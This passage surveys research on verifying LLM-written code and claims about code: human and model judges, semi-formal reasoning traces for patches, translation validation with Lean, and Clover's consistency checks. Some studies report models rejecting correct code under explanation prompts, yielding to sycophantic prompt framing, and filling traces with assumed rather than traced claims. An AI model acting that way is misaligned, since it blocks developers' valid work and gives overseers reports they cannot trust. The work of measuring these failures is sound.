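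*Code Semantic Zooming* (Ba, Thorgeirsson and Su, 2025) relies on a model for the whole translation. Its code editor extension turns a program into pseudocode that the user can expand, collapse and edit, and a model changes the code to match. The pseudocode follows a small grammar for loops and conditions, but the model can write anything in the sentences inside them. For instance, expanding the line about computer play in a number puzzle shows that the program chooses its moves by a simple rule. This pseudocode is easier to read than VLP's copied expressions, but nothing prevents the model from leaving out or misdescribing a step. The evidence for the tool is two case studies, each on a program of about 500 lines.

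### How well people judge statements about code

VLP and similar systems depend on people noticing when a statement about a program is wrong. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether programmers notice such errors, using 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals. Each participant saw ten short functions, each paired with an assertion, a line of code stating something that should be true of the output. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and half were wrong. Participants could assume the function was correct and had to decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

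Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, whether or not their answers were right. Experience with Python or with assertions made no measurable difference.

The largest gap was for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% noticed that the other one was wrong:

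```python
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
    if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

Here `ret` is the function's output. The line leaves duplicates from the first list in place because it applies the count of 1 to the output, not to that list. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the assertion requires two. The line still seems to cover every requirement because it sorts the values, checks that they are in both lists and includes a count of 1.

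In a follow-up study, ten participants explained their thinking aloud. They often compared an assertion with the description part by part, which VLP's links make easier. This worked well when a requirement was missing. It works less well when every requirement seems to be there but one has the wrong effect, as in the example above.

These results can be turned into a rough estimate of what a review achieves. Suppose 10% of the statements a user sees are wrong, and the user judges them as accurately as the participants did. The user would accept 51% of the wrong statements and 73.9% of the correct ones:

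```
wrong share of accepted statements
  = (0.10 × 0.51) / (0.10 × 0.51 + 0.90 × 0.739)
  ≈ 7%
```

The review would only reduce the share of wrong statements from 10% to about 7%, and the user would reject about a quarter of the correct ones. A wrong statement that the user accepts can also lead to bugs later. If a user confirmed the assertion about common elements, a tool like CrossHair would report the correct function as faulty, and a model might then change it to return duplicates.

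Explanations in ordinary language did not help overall. Kaufman and colleagues added a comment to most of the assertions. Some matched the assertion exactly, and others were too strict, incomplete or wrong. Participants were no more accurate with an exact comment than with none, and incomplete comments lowered accuracy compared with exact ones. Participants judged 54.3% of assertions correctly with an incomplete comment and 62.7% with no comment, although this difference may be due to chance. They also felt more confident with an incomplete comment than with none. A description that omits a detail may therefore be worse than no description, because it makes readers feel that they understand the code.

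People may do better with a system like VLP. Its users judge short statements in words instead of Python expressions, and they compare these with what they want instead of with someone else's function. They also see only the lines the system flags as suspicious. But half the assertions in the experiment were wrong, and participants were looking for mistakes. Someone who has just accepted 20 correct statements may read the next one less carefully.

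### Confirming a formal version of the request

Some systems have users check a formal statement of the request, while a verifier checks the code. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, built Astrogator, which does this for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing remote computers. The user confirms a formal query that states precisely, in language close to ordinary English, what the program should do. Like CrossHair, Astrogator then works through the model-written code symbolically, and it checks whether the resulting behaviour meets the query's requirements.

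On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified 83% of the correct programs and identified 92% of the incorrect ones. These figures measure the verifier's performance, not how often a user would notice a mistake in the query.

Astrogator can catch mistakes that are easy to miss in a description. One task was to set an environment variable permanently by changing a line in a settings file. Some programs searched for a line beginning with the variable's name but left out the equals sign that should follow it, so a program meant to change `key` could overwrite `keys`. A description would probably say that the program replaces the line for `key`, and the user would have no reason to object. Other programs used the wrong name for a software package on one version of Linux. VLP's documentation would leave users to judge such details, whereas Astrogator checks them with built-in knowledge about Ansible. Providing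 this knowledge for everything a Python program might do would be much harder.

The query has a different weakness because it starts from the user's request. A user who asks for a new file at a certain location may not specify who owns the file or who may read it, and the query may omit this too. Councilman and colleagues expect that a query will usually allow more programs than the user would accept, so a verified program can still do something unwanted. They propose that the system identify such ambiguities for the user to resolve. Documentation based on the code, by contrast, can show choices that the user never thought to mention.

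Claimcheck is a tool for checking formal statements that the user cannot easily read. Fernanda announced it in *New open tool* in February 2026 for Midspiral, a maker of verification tools. A proof can guarantee that a program satisfies a formal statement, or lemma, but the lemma may not express what the user wanted. Claimcheck has a language model restate each lemma in English without seeing the original requirement, so that the model cannot simply repeat it. Claimcheck then compares the restatement with the requirement and reports any disagreement.

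Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page, which describes a version of the tool for another verification system, includes an example function that takes a number x and a range from lo to hi. The function's description promises to clamp x into the range, which normally means returning x if it lies within the range and the nearest limit if it does not. The formal statement requires only that the result be between lo and hi, inclusive, so a function that always returned lo would provably satisfy it. An accurate restatement would say that the result lies between the two limits, without mentioning x, so comparing it with the description could expose the gap. The comparison may still miss it, because the description also says that the result never falls outside the range, which matches the restatement.

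## Structured written traces as a substitute for running code

Descriptions of finished code often leave out details, and people often accept descriptions that are wrong. A trace for one test leaves less room for vagueness because it has to end in a pass or a fail. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) had language models write such traces for changes to large software projects without running the projects. Running a project's tests means installing everything the project depends on, which is expensive for a company that needs verdicts on thousands of changes to train a coding model.

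The main task is to compare two patches (sets of changes to a project's code) that try to fix the same problem, and decide whether the project's tests would give the same results with both. The model works as an agent, which means it can take multiple steps, here up to 100, to search and read files. It cannot run the project or its tests, but it may run small separate scripts to check how Python behaves.

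In one version of the experiment, the agent reasons freely and answers yes or no. In the other, it has to fill in a form, a method that Ugare and Chandra, who work at Meta, call semi-formal reasoning:

1. Premises: what each patch changes and what the tests check.
2. Traces: whether each relevant test passes or fails with each patch, and how the code leads to that result.
3. Counterexample: a test whose result differs between the patches, or the reason why there is none.
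4. Conclusion: whether the patches are equivalent, given the results above.

### Two patches for Django

One pair of patches comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django printed two-digit years incorrectly for years before 1000. For the year 476, it should print 76. Slightly simplified, the two patches are:

```python
# Patch 1
text = format(year, "04d")
return text[-2:]

# Patch 2
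return "%02d" % (year % 100)
```

The agent that reasoned freely concluded that the patches were equivalent because it assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function, which would turn 476 into "0476", and the first patch would then keep the last two digits. But the file that the patches change defines its own `format`, which Python uses instead of the built-in one. Django's `format` works on dates. It replaces the `d` in "04d" with the day of the month, and the number 476 has no day, so the first patch crashes.

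The agent with the form had to explain what the test would do with the first patch. When the agent reached `format` in its trace, it searched the file, found the definition on line 340 and named the test that would fail. Running that test would have revealed the crash. Trying the call in a separate script, which the rules allowed, would have misled the agent, because `format(476, "04d")` returns "0476" outside Django's file.

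### Accuracy on patches

Ugare and Chandra tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs of patches for real Python projects. They chose hard cases, including pairs that look alike even though only one patch passes all the tests.

| | Free reasoning | Form |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs correct (%) | 78.2 | 88.8 |
| Equivalent pairs correct (%) | 78.0 | 93.0 |
| Differing pairs correct (%) | 78.6 | 82.9 |
| Average steps | 10.1 | 28.2 |

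These percentages imply 100 equivalent pairs and 70 that differed. With the form, false alarms on equivalent pairs fell from 22 to 7, but missed differences fell only from 15 to 12, which could easily be chance. The agent still missed about one difference in six. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms, so the Django example, in which the form exposes a difference, is not typical of it.

The agent also took about 2.8 times as many steps with the form as with free reasoning, although both versions had the same limit of 100 steps. Some of the gain may therefore come from reading more code.

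In a second experiment, the agent compared 200 randomly chosen patches with the official fixes. Half of the patches were correct, and the agent could read the tests, as it could in the first.

| Method | Sonnet 4.5 (%) | Opus 4.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, patches and problem only | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| Exploring the project, free reasoning | 84.5 | 87.0 |
| Exploring the project, form | 91.5 | 93.0 |

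Exploring the project barely helped Opus until it also had the form for writing a structured trace, which cut its errors from 26 to 14. A simple comparison of the patches' text, with no language model, reached 73%, but its threshold was tuned on the same patches used to test it.

### What the error rates mean for a reviewer

Suppose a company has the agent compare each new patch with a correct fix and rejects the patch if the agent finds a difference. Assume that the error rates on the 170 hard pairs apply, and that they stay the same however many patches are wrong. With the form, the agent then accepts 17.1% of wrong patches and rejects 7% of correct ones. If w is the share of patches that are wrong, the company can expect:

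```
wrong share of accepted patches
  = (w × 0.171) / (w × 0.171 + (1 − w) × 0.93)
```

The table applies this to 1,000 patches.

| Patches that are wrong | Method | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Wrong share of accepted | Wrong share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Free reasoning | 11 | 209 | 1.4% | 16% |
| 5% | Form | 9 | 67 | 1.0% | 38% |
| 50% | Free reasoning | 107 | 110 | 22% | 78% |
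| 50% | Form | 86 | 35 | 16% | 92% |

When 5% of patches are wrong, using the form means developers investigate about 140 fewer false alarms but catch only one or two more wrong patches. Most rejected patches are still correct. When half the patches are wrong, nearly all rejected patches are wrong, but so is about one in six accepted patches, so a company would still have to run the tests on the patches it accepts.

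Ordinary patches are probably easier to judge than these pairs. Opus made 14 errors with the form on the 200 random patches. Ugare and Chandra did not report how many of these were wrong patches accepted and how many were correct patches rejected, so Opus accepted at most 14% of the wrong patches, and possibly far fewer. But a reviewer of new code seldom has a correct fix to compare it with, and would probably make more mistakes without one.

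### Finding bugs and answering questions

Ugare and Chandra adapted the form to two other tasks. In one, fault localisation, the agent reads a failing test and looks for the faulty lines. It succeeds if its five best guesses cover every place the developers later changed. On 43 bugs in Java projects, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 60.5% with free reasoning and 72.1% with the form. On a larger sample of 90 bugs, the form raised Opus 4.5's score from 43.3% to 47.8%, or four more bugs, but Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 31.1% to 30.0%.

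One bug in Mockito, a Java testing library, made the program call the same function repeatedly until it crashed. The agent blamed the function that crashed when it reasoned freely. With the form, it worked through how the program had stored its data and found the function that the developers had fixed, which had earlier overwritten a safe entry with one that pointed to itself.

The other task consisted of 15 questions about real projects, and two language models graded the answers against experts' criteria. The form raised Opus 4.5's score from 78.3% to 87.0%, but Sonnet 4.5's only from 84.2% to 84.8%.

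The form can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In one example, the agent had to decide whether a program needed its check for a missing build directory. It traced five functions, found that the directory could be missing and confidently answered yes, but it had overlooked later code that already handled the problem.

### Whether the form is a certificate

In computing, a certificate usually means evidence that a simple program can check without trusting whoever produced it. For example, anyone can confirm a claimed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors. Ugare and Chandra call their form a certificate and say that an agent using it "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but no program checked the steps. For the patches, they graded only the final answers, and they acknowledge that an agent can reach a right answer through flawed reasoning.

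Their analysis of Opus's remaining errors on the 200 patches shows that the form did not prevent either problem. They found three main types of failure:

- The agent assumed what a function did instead of tracing it, despite the instructions.
- It guessed what a library function did from its name, because it could not see the source code.
- It noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly decided that the difference would not affect the tests.

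An agent can complete the form by guessing instead of tracing the code. For the faulty window function, it could incorrectly write that the loop visits every later number and conclude that the test passes.

Ugare and Chandra designed the forms to be easier for people to check than a full record of the agent's work, but they did not test whether people can check them. Even a perfect check of the written claims would miss some bugs. Wang, Huang and colleagues traced many failed patches to false claims, but they also found defects in changes that were not covered in the reasoning.

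### Models as judges of claims about code

A second model could check the first one's claims. *CRJudgeBench* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar skill with comments from code reviews, in which developers discuss a proposed change before accepting it. Each comment makes a technical claim about the code, and an agent must explore the project and decide whether the claim is correct.

The benchmark has 764 correct comments and 435 wrong ones from real Python projects. Only 65 of the wrong comments are genuine reviewer mistakes. The researchers made the other 370 from correct comments by reversing a statement (such as "these imports are not used"), replacing the name of a piece of code, or attaching the comment to a different place in the patch. Three Python experts confirmed that the altered comments were wrong.

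These are results for some of the models on the 359 test comments:

| Model | Correct comments recognised (%) | Wrong comments caught (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 98.7 | 20.8 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.7 | 11.5 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.4 | 9.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 87.8 | 2.3 | 56.8 |
| Sentinel | 98.7 | 37.7 | 76.6 |

GPT-5.5 scored barely higher than the 63.8% an agent would get by accepting every comment without checking. The scoring was also lenient, since it counted an answer as correct if the model found and corrected the error along the way, even if its final verdict was wrong. Sentinel, a version of Qwen3-Coder-30B that Pan and colleagues trained to look for evidence, still missed more than 60% of the wrong comments.

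The results may not carry over fully to claims in a filled-in form. About 40% of the altered comments had only been moved, and a model might accept a moved comment because it is true of its original place. Still, the models accepted 91% to 95% of all the comments before special training, so a company using one of these models to check forms would have little reason to trust its approval.

### Review prompts that made models reject correct code

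Asking for more written reasoning can also make verdicts worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) tested five models on short Python functions, each with a description of what it should do. Each function came in a correct and a faulty version, and the models had to judge each version without running it. Of the three prompts used, the first asked only for a yes or no, the second also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. The table shows results for the functions from HumanEval.

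| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only (%) | With explanation (%) | With explanation and fix (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 |

All five models rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest. They also accepted slightly less faulty code. With the longest prompt, GPT-4o accepted no faulty functions, down from four, but rejected 120 correct ones, up from 43.

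Ugare and Chandra's form had the opposite effect on false alarms from Jin and Chen's prompts, possibly because of the order of the writing. The form puts the conclusion last, whereas Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so the explanation came too late to correct it. Their longest prompt also asked for further work only if the verdict was no, which may have suggested that the code had a fault.

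Before the agent can call two patches different, the form also requires it to give a specific test that would fail. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Nearly half were broad claims of faulty logic, often without an input that would show the fault, and another 14% relied on a requirement that was not in the description. Jin and Chen suggest asking for a concrete counterexample. Ugare and Chandra's agent had another advantage because it could compare a patch with another solution to the same problem. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

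*Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on finding code smells, which are signs of poor design. Changing only the prompt's wording changed between 40% and 72% of their verdicts. When the prompt claimed that the code had already passed an automated check, the models missed every case of some smells.

Some of the rejections in Jin and Chen's experiment may have been fair, because a short description can allow behaviour that the benchmark's solution does not have. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a replication, therefore scores each answer against both the original labels and audited ones. It also cites a test in which twelve current models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Some newer models evidently still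 reject a lot of correct code.

Jin and Chen also found that models often misdiagnosed the bug when they rightly rejected a faulty function. The models' explanations named the right type of bug in only 38% to 75% of these cases, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures probably understate the models' ability. In one example, a loop that should have run until a number reached 0 stopped at 12 instead. The explanation described exactly this, but GPT-4o, which graded the explanations, marked the diagnosis wrong because it referred to missing logic, while the bug was labeled as a wrong value.

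Their remedy was a program that ran both the rejected function and the model's proposed fix on tests, and usually reversed the rejection if the original function passed. This lowered GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 70.7% to 23.2%. But the method depends on running tests, including the benchmark's own, so it is of little use to someone who cannot run any.

### Later tests on newer patches

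*Agentic Interpretation* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of Ugare and Chandra's experiment. It compares the form with free reasoning on two sets of recent patches, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The agent had to predict whether a patch would pass its tests, and could read the tests but not the official fix.

| Model | SWE-bench-Live, free (%) | SWE-bench-Live, form (%) | DeepSWE, free (%) | DeepSWE, form (%) |
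|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 65.5 | 69.0 |
| GLM-5 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 54.7 | 51.6 | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 6.2 | 4.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

Half the patches in each set were wrong, so guessing would score about 50%. Qwen3-Next-80B scored far less because it usually gave no verdict, which counted as a wrong answer. The form slightly lowered accuracy for every model on the first set and slightly raised it on the second. Each of these results comes from a single run, and most of the differences are too small to mean much. The form did not help GLM-5 find bugs in Java projects either. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the first guess is always right and 0.5 if the second always is, fell from 0.323 to 0.240 with the form.

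The lack of an official fix likely contributed to the weaker results. Opus 4.8 is newer than the model that scored 93% in Ugare and Chandra's second test, but it scored below 70% here. The patches were also harder, with a median DeepSWE solution of 844 lines. The weaker models approved nearly everything, unlike Jin and Chen's reviewers. In a large project, an agent may approve a patch because it has not found the fault, whereas a fault in a short function is easy to imagine.

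He and colleagues used the form mainly as a baseline for their own system, in which a conventional program checks that each cited line exists and rejects verdicts that contradict the agent's records. This raised GLM-5's accuracy on SWE-bench-Live to 63.0%, but Opus 4.8's only to 70.8%.

Tracing may be more useful to an agent that is still writing the code. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* describes DeskCheck, a system that makes an agent trace the code when it looks for a bug and again after it writes a patch. On 731 problems from real projects, DeskCheck raised the share solved by between 6.29% and 10.53%, depending on the model and the system it was compared with. In one case, a function had to report an error if the program's parent process called it. An ordinary agent spent 14 steps trying to set up a test, gave up and submitted a faulty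 patch. DeskCheck wrote the same patch, traced it, found that the function would not report the error and corrected the condition. DeskCheck also writes tests, so its results show what tracing adds to testing.

Ugare and Chandra hope that judging code by reading it can replace running tests when companies train coding models. Zeng, Shi and colleagues tried this in *Dockerless* (2026) with a model trained specifically to judge patches. The model writes a few questions about a patch, searches the project for answers and compares the patch with the official fix. It scored a random correct patch above a random wrong one 81.0% of the time on one benchmark and 72.1% on another, while the best models without this training reached 75.9% and 63.9%.

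Zeng and colleagues then used these scores as rewards to train a small coding model. The model solved 62.0%, 50.0% and 35.2% of problems on three benchmarks, compared with 62.4%, 51.3% and 35.7% for a model rewarded by real tests. The small gaps partly reflect how little this stage of training added, which was at most 3.6 points even with real tests. Training can also tolerate some wrong verdicts, since each one has only a small effect on the model, whereas a reviewer who wrongly accepts a patch lets its bug into the software.

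## Checking a translation or a trace with formal tools

Compiler developers have long dealt with a similar problem. A compiler translates a program into a form that a computer can run, often rewriting it to make it faster, and almost nobody reads the result. An error in the rewriting can break a correct program, just as a coding mistake can spoil a correct plan. Unlike someone who reviews code against pseudocode, compiler developers can sometimes prove that the translation is right.

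### Proving the compiler or checking each translation

One approach is to prove that the compiler is correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues did this for CompCert, a C compiler, using the proof assistant Coq, which checks mathematical proofs step by step. Such a proof covers every program the compiler will translate, so nobody has to check individual outputs. But the proof depends on how the compiler works, so developers who change an optimisation may have to prove it correct again.

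Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed translation validation in 1998, and Necula applied it to an optimising compiler in 2000. After each translation, a separate program called a validator tries to prove that the output behaves as the source allows. If the proof fails, the developers can keep the unoptimised version or look for the bug. The compiler itself is not proved correct and may contain many errors, as long as the validator catches the ones that affect the translation being checked. But every translation needs its own proof, and the validator may reject a correct translation because the proof is too hard to find.

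### A loop and its faster version

The window task illustrates such a proof. Suppose an optimiser turns a slow program, which adds up every group of k numbers from scratch, into the sliding version. In the code below, n is the length of the list, k is between 1 and n, and `nums[s:s+k]` is the k numbers starting at position s.

```python
# Source
best = sum(nums[0:k])
s = 1
while s + k <= n:
    best = max(best, sum(nums[s:s+k]))
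    s = s + 1
return best

# Optimised version
window = sum(nums[0:k])
top = window
i = k
while i < n:
    window = window + nums[i] - nums[i-k]
    top = max(top, window)
    i = i + 1
return top
```

The two programs use different variables, so the validator needs a relation between them. This one should hold each time both programs reach the top of their loops:

```
i      = s + k − 1
top    = best
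window = nums[s−1] + … + nums[s+k−2]
```

A solver, which is a program that searches for values that break a logical statement, then has to prove four conditions:

1. Start: the relation holds when s = 1 and i = k.
2. Stopping: if the relation holds, s + k ≤ n is true exactly when i < n is true.
3. Step: if the relation holds and both loops continue, it holds again after one more pass.
4. Result: if the relation holds when the loops stop, both programs return the same number.

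The step condition takes the most work. Since i = s + k − 1, the optimised version adds `nums[s+k-1]` to the window and subtracts `nums[s-1]`. The result is the sum of the k numbers starting at position s, which the source calculates from scratch. Together, the four conditions cover every list and every number of passes, because each pass starts from the relation that the previous one preserved.

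If the optimiser makes the earlier mistake and writes `i < n - 1`, the stopping condition fails when s + k = n, because the source makes one more pass and the optimised version does not. The proof fails whatever numbers the list contains, whereas a test misses this bug on some lists. A failed proof may also mean that the relation was badly chosen, so a validator looks for an input on which the outputs differ, such as 4, 1, 2, 7.

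The proof also depends on the language's rules for integers, so the same translation can be correct in Python but wrong in C. Python's integers have no fixed limit, but C's do, and C does not define what happens when signed arithmetic exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 127, k is 2 and the list is 60, 40, 50. The source adds 40 and 50 to get 90. The optimised version adds 50 to 100 before subtracting 60, and the intermediate result of 150 exceeds the limit.

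### Why pseudocode cannot take the place of the source

People don't have to trust the optimiser or whatever proposes the relation, but they do have to trust the checker and the formal definitions of the two languages. If the proposed relation is wrong, it fails one of the conditions.

Pseudocode lacks the exact definitions that a solver needs. The solver can compare `s + k <= n` with `i < n` because both have exact meanings, but before it can compare "each later number in the list" with anything, someone must decide which positions the phrase covers and how the numbers behave. Lamport's PlusCal, an algorithm language that resembles pseudocode, settles those questions, but the author has to write algorithms precisely enough to fit it. Documentation generated from code by fixed rules comes closer to having exact meanings, except where a model has described a library call in its own words.

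### Language models that write proofs for LLVM

Even when both languages are exact, someone has to find the proof that a translation between them is correct. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, used a language model to find such proofs. LLVM is a set of compiler tools that many programming languages share. It turns programs into an intermediate language and optimises them in that form. Its developers already check these optimisations with Alive2, a validator that relies on an automatic solver. Alive2 can run out of time on difficult arithmetic, checks numbers of only one size at a time, such as 32 bits, and follows loops only up to a fixed number of passes.

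The new system, Trivet, uses Lean, a proof assistant like Coq. It divides the work as follows:

- A conventional program reads the source and the optimised version and writes the theorem that Lean must check. It also proves the routine cases and leaves gaps for the rest.
- GPT-5.5 fills the gaps and revises its work when Lean reports an error.
- At the same time, GPT-5.5 looks for an input on which the optimised version misbehaves. If it proposes one, a conventional program turns it into a proof that the translation is wrong.
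- Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs, accepts or rejects each proof.

Trivet also checks that a correctness proof has no gaps and assumes only Lean's standard axioms, and that the model has not changed the theorem or either version of the code.

The theorem requires the optimised version to return the same value as the source whenever the source returns a proper value. If the source does something undefined, such as dividing by zero, the optimised version may do anything.

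One of the examples replaces a loop with a division. The source divides n by a, rounds down to get x, and then counts in q how many times it can subtract b from x. The optimised version divides n by a × b and rounds down. For n = 100, a = 3 and b = 5, x starts at 33, the loop subtracts 5 six times, and 100 / 15 also rounds down to 6. GPT-5.5 had to find a statement that stays true on every pass, and it proposed this one, along with conditions that rule out overflow:

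```
q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋
```

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. For instance, after three subtractions, q is 3 and x is 18, so the left side is 3 + 3 = 6. When x is less than b, the fraction rounds down to 0 and q equals the result of the division. The model also had to prove that each subtraction keeps the statement true, and Lean checked the proof.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 148 translations, half of them wrong:

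| | Correct translations proved | Wrong translations refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Without loops | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| With a loop | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

In the unresolved case, the multiplication x × n replaced a loop that adds x to a total n times. The two differ only when n is 0 and x is "poison", LLVM's marker for an ill-defined value, such as the result of an overflow. The loop then returns 0 because it never uses x, while the multiplication returns poison. GPT-5.5 did not find this input in five attempts, so Trivet gave no verdict rather than a wrong one.

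Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 correct translations that had no loops and used fixed number sizes. The comparison favours Trivet because the researchers chose half of the 30 for being hard for solvers like Alive2. On the easier half, Alive2 took less than a second per translation and Trivet took about eight minutes on average. On the harder half, Alive2 proved only five within two hours, while Trivet proved all 15.

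The conventional program contributed a lot. When GPT-5.5 had to write whole proofs alone, it proved 47 of the 60 correct loop-free translations. On those 47, the average cost was $13.23, compared with $1.47 in the full system.

The method currently handles only whole-number calculations. It accepts loops only if they have a single simple form and the optimised version removes them. Its results also depend on Lean definitions of LLVM's instructions, which the researchers extended. If one of those definitions were wrong, Lean could accept a proof about behaviour that LLVM does not have.

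### Turning an explanation into logical facts

A trace or explanation of code is written in ordinary language, so it must be translated into a formal version before a tool can check it. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) used a model for this translation. An agent answers a question about a program and explains its reasoning. A model then rewrites the explanation as facts in a fixed vocabulary, such as "this variable has no initial value at line 375" or "the value of this variable flows to that one". A logic engine works out what follows from these facts.

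For the explanation to show that the code has some property, two implications must hold:

```
what the code does      ⇒  what the model claims
what the model claims   ⇒  the property in question
```

Sistla and colleagues checked only whether the claims imply the property. They did not check whether the claims follow from the code, which they left for future work, but they suggested that a compiler or code-analysis tool could supply the facts about the code.

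A short program, modelled on the one they use to explain the method, can show why this matters:

```
1. int start = 0;
2. int extra = 7;
3. output(extra);
4. int copy = start;
5. output(copy);
```

The program should pass only zeros to `output`, and line 3 breaks this rule. An accurate list of facts includes that `extra` is not zero, so the engine reports that the program is unsafe. If the model misreads line 2 and lists `extra` as zero, the engine finds no non-zero value that reaches `output` and reports no violation. Every inference is valid, but the program still outputs 7. Leaving out the fact about `extra` would have the same effect.

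Likewise, in the window task, if the loop visits every later number, then the function considers every group of neighbours. The logic engine could confirm this inference even for the faulty function. Checking inferences goes further than any check made on the semi-formal traces for patches, but it does not catch their most common weakness, which was wrong claims about what the code did.

### Memory errors and equivalent programs

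The first experiment used 20 real bugs in which a program read a variable that had no initial value. A testing tool had already found the bugs, so the agent only had to explain them. To validate an explanation, the engine had to find a variable without a value, a flow from it to another variable, and a use of that variable.

The agent, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, explained each of the 20 bugs five times, and a person judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The engine validated 18 of these 88 when a model extracted the facts once, and 36 when the model extracted them five times and the researchers combined the results. It validated at least one explanation for 13 of the bugs. Most failures occurred because the model left out facts that the explanation contained. The engine validated none of the 12 explanations the person had rejected, but an invented flow between two variables could have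 made a false explanation pass.

In the second experiment, an agent decided whether 20 pairs of programs did the same thing. It was wrong about eight, and the verifier caught six of these mistakes. For example, one program checked a message with a function called `has_value`, and the other used `IsEmpty`. The agent assumed that the two were opposites. The verifier had only their names, so it treated them as different functions and did not accept the programs as equivalent. The functions did differ, since one read a stored flag and the other measured the message's size.

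This caution also made the verifier reject three correct answers, including one about a `switch` statement rewritten as a series of `if` statements. The published counts give the following totals:

| | Equivalent pairs judged correctly | Different pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Verifier | 3 of 8 | 12 of 12 |
| Always answering "different" | 0 of 8 | 12 of 12 |

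A rule that labeled every pair as different would have caught the same six mistakes. The verifier improved on that rule by confirming three equivalent pairs, which is a small basis for judging the method. The researchers had also chosen 15 of the 20 pairs because their vocabulary could fully describe those pairs.

Another way to test a model's claims is to write them as assertions and run them with the code. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) takes this approach. Its example of a weak assertion is that a list's length is at least 0, which is always true, even in faulty programs. A stronger assertion would expose a false claim, but only if someone runs the code on an input that makes the assertion fail.

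### Clover's six consistency checks

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compared three versions of the same function: the code, a description in words, and formal annotations, which state what the function requires of its input and guarantees about its output. For a function that returns the largest number in a list, the annotations require that the list is not empty and guarantee that the result is in the list and is at least as large as every element.

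The functions are in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier proves that the code satisfies the annotations. But annotations can be too weak. Without the last guarantee above, for example, a function that always returned an enormous number might satisfy the others. Clover therefore runs five more checks, in which GPT-4 reconstructs one version from another and Clover compares the result with the original.

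Sun and colleagues tested this on 60 textbook functions and 240 altered versions, made by changing one or two of the three parts so that Dafny's proof would still succeed. The table shows the results with up to ten attempts per check. The totals for the altered versions are sums of the published counts.

| Check | How Clover compares the two | Correct functions accepted (of 60) | Altered versions rejected (of 240) |
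|---|---|---|---|
| Code satisfies annotations | Dafny proof | 60 | 0 |
| Annotations to new code | Outputs on five inputs | 57 | 67 |
| Annotations to new description | GPT-4's judgement | 60 | 78 |
| Description to new annotations | Dafny proof | 53 | 204 |
| Code to new description | GPT-4's judgement | 60 | 137 |
| Description to new code | Outputs on five inputs | 56 | 114 |
| All six together | | 52 | 240 |

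Clover rejected every altered version and accepted 87% of the correct functions, or 75% with only one attempt per check. The strongest single check used a proof to compare two sets of annotations. The comparisons of descriptions were the most lenient, because GPT-4 often failed to detect added or missing information. On 33 functions from another collection, Clover accepted 24 of the 27 correct ones and rejected all six faulty ones.

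The test left out functions in which all three parts had changed. Sun and colleagues reasoned that if the new parts still agreed, they would form a correct version of some other function. That is true, but the same thing happens when a model misreads a request and writes all three parts from its misreading. Clover assumes that the description is precise and gives the right task, so its checks cannot reveal that the user wanted something else.

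### Success rates for verified code

Models have quickly become better at writing proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) defines "vericoding" as writing code from a formal specification, along with a proof that the code meets the specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. At least one of nine models solved 82% of the tested tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. The best single model solved 68%, 31% and 18%, respectively.

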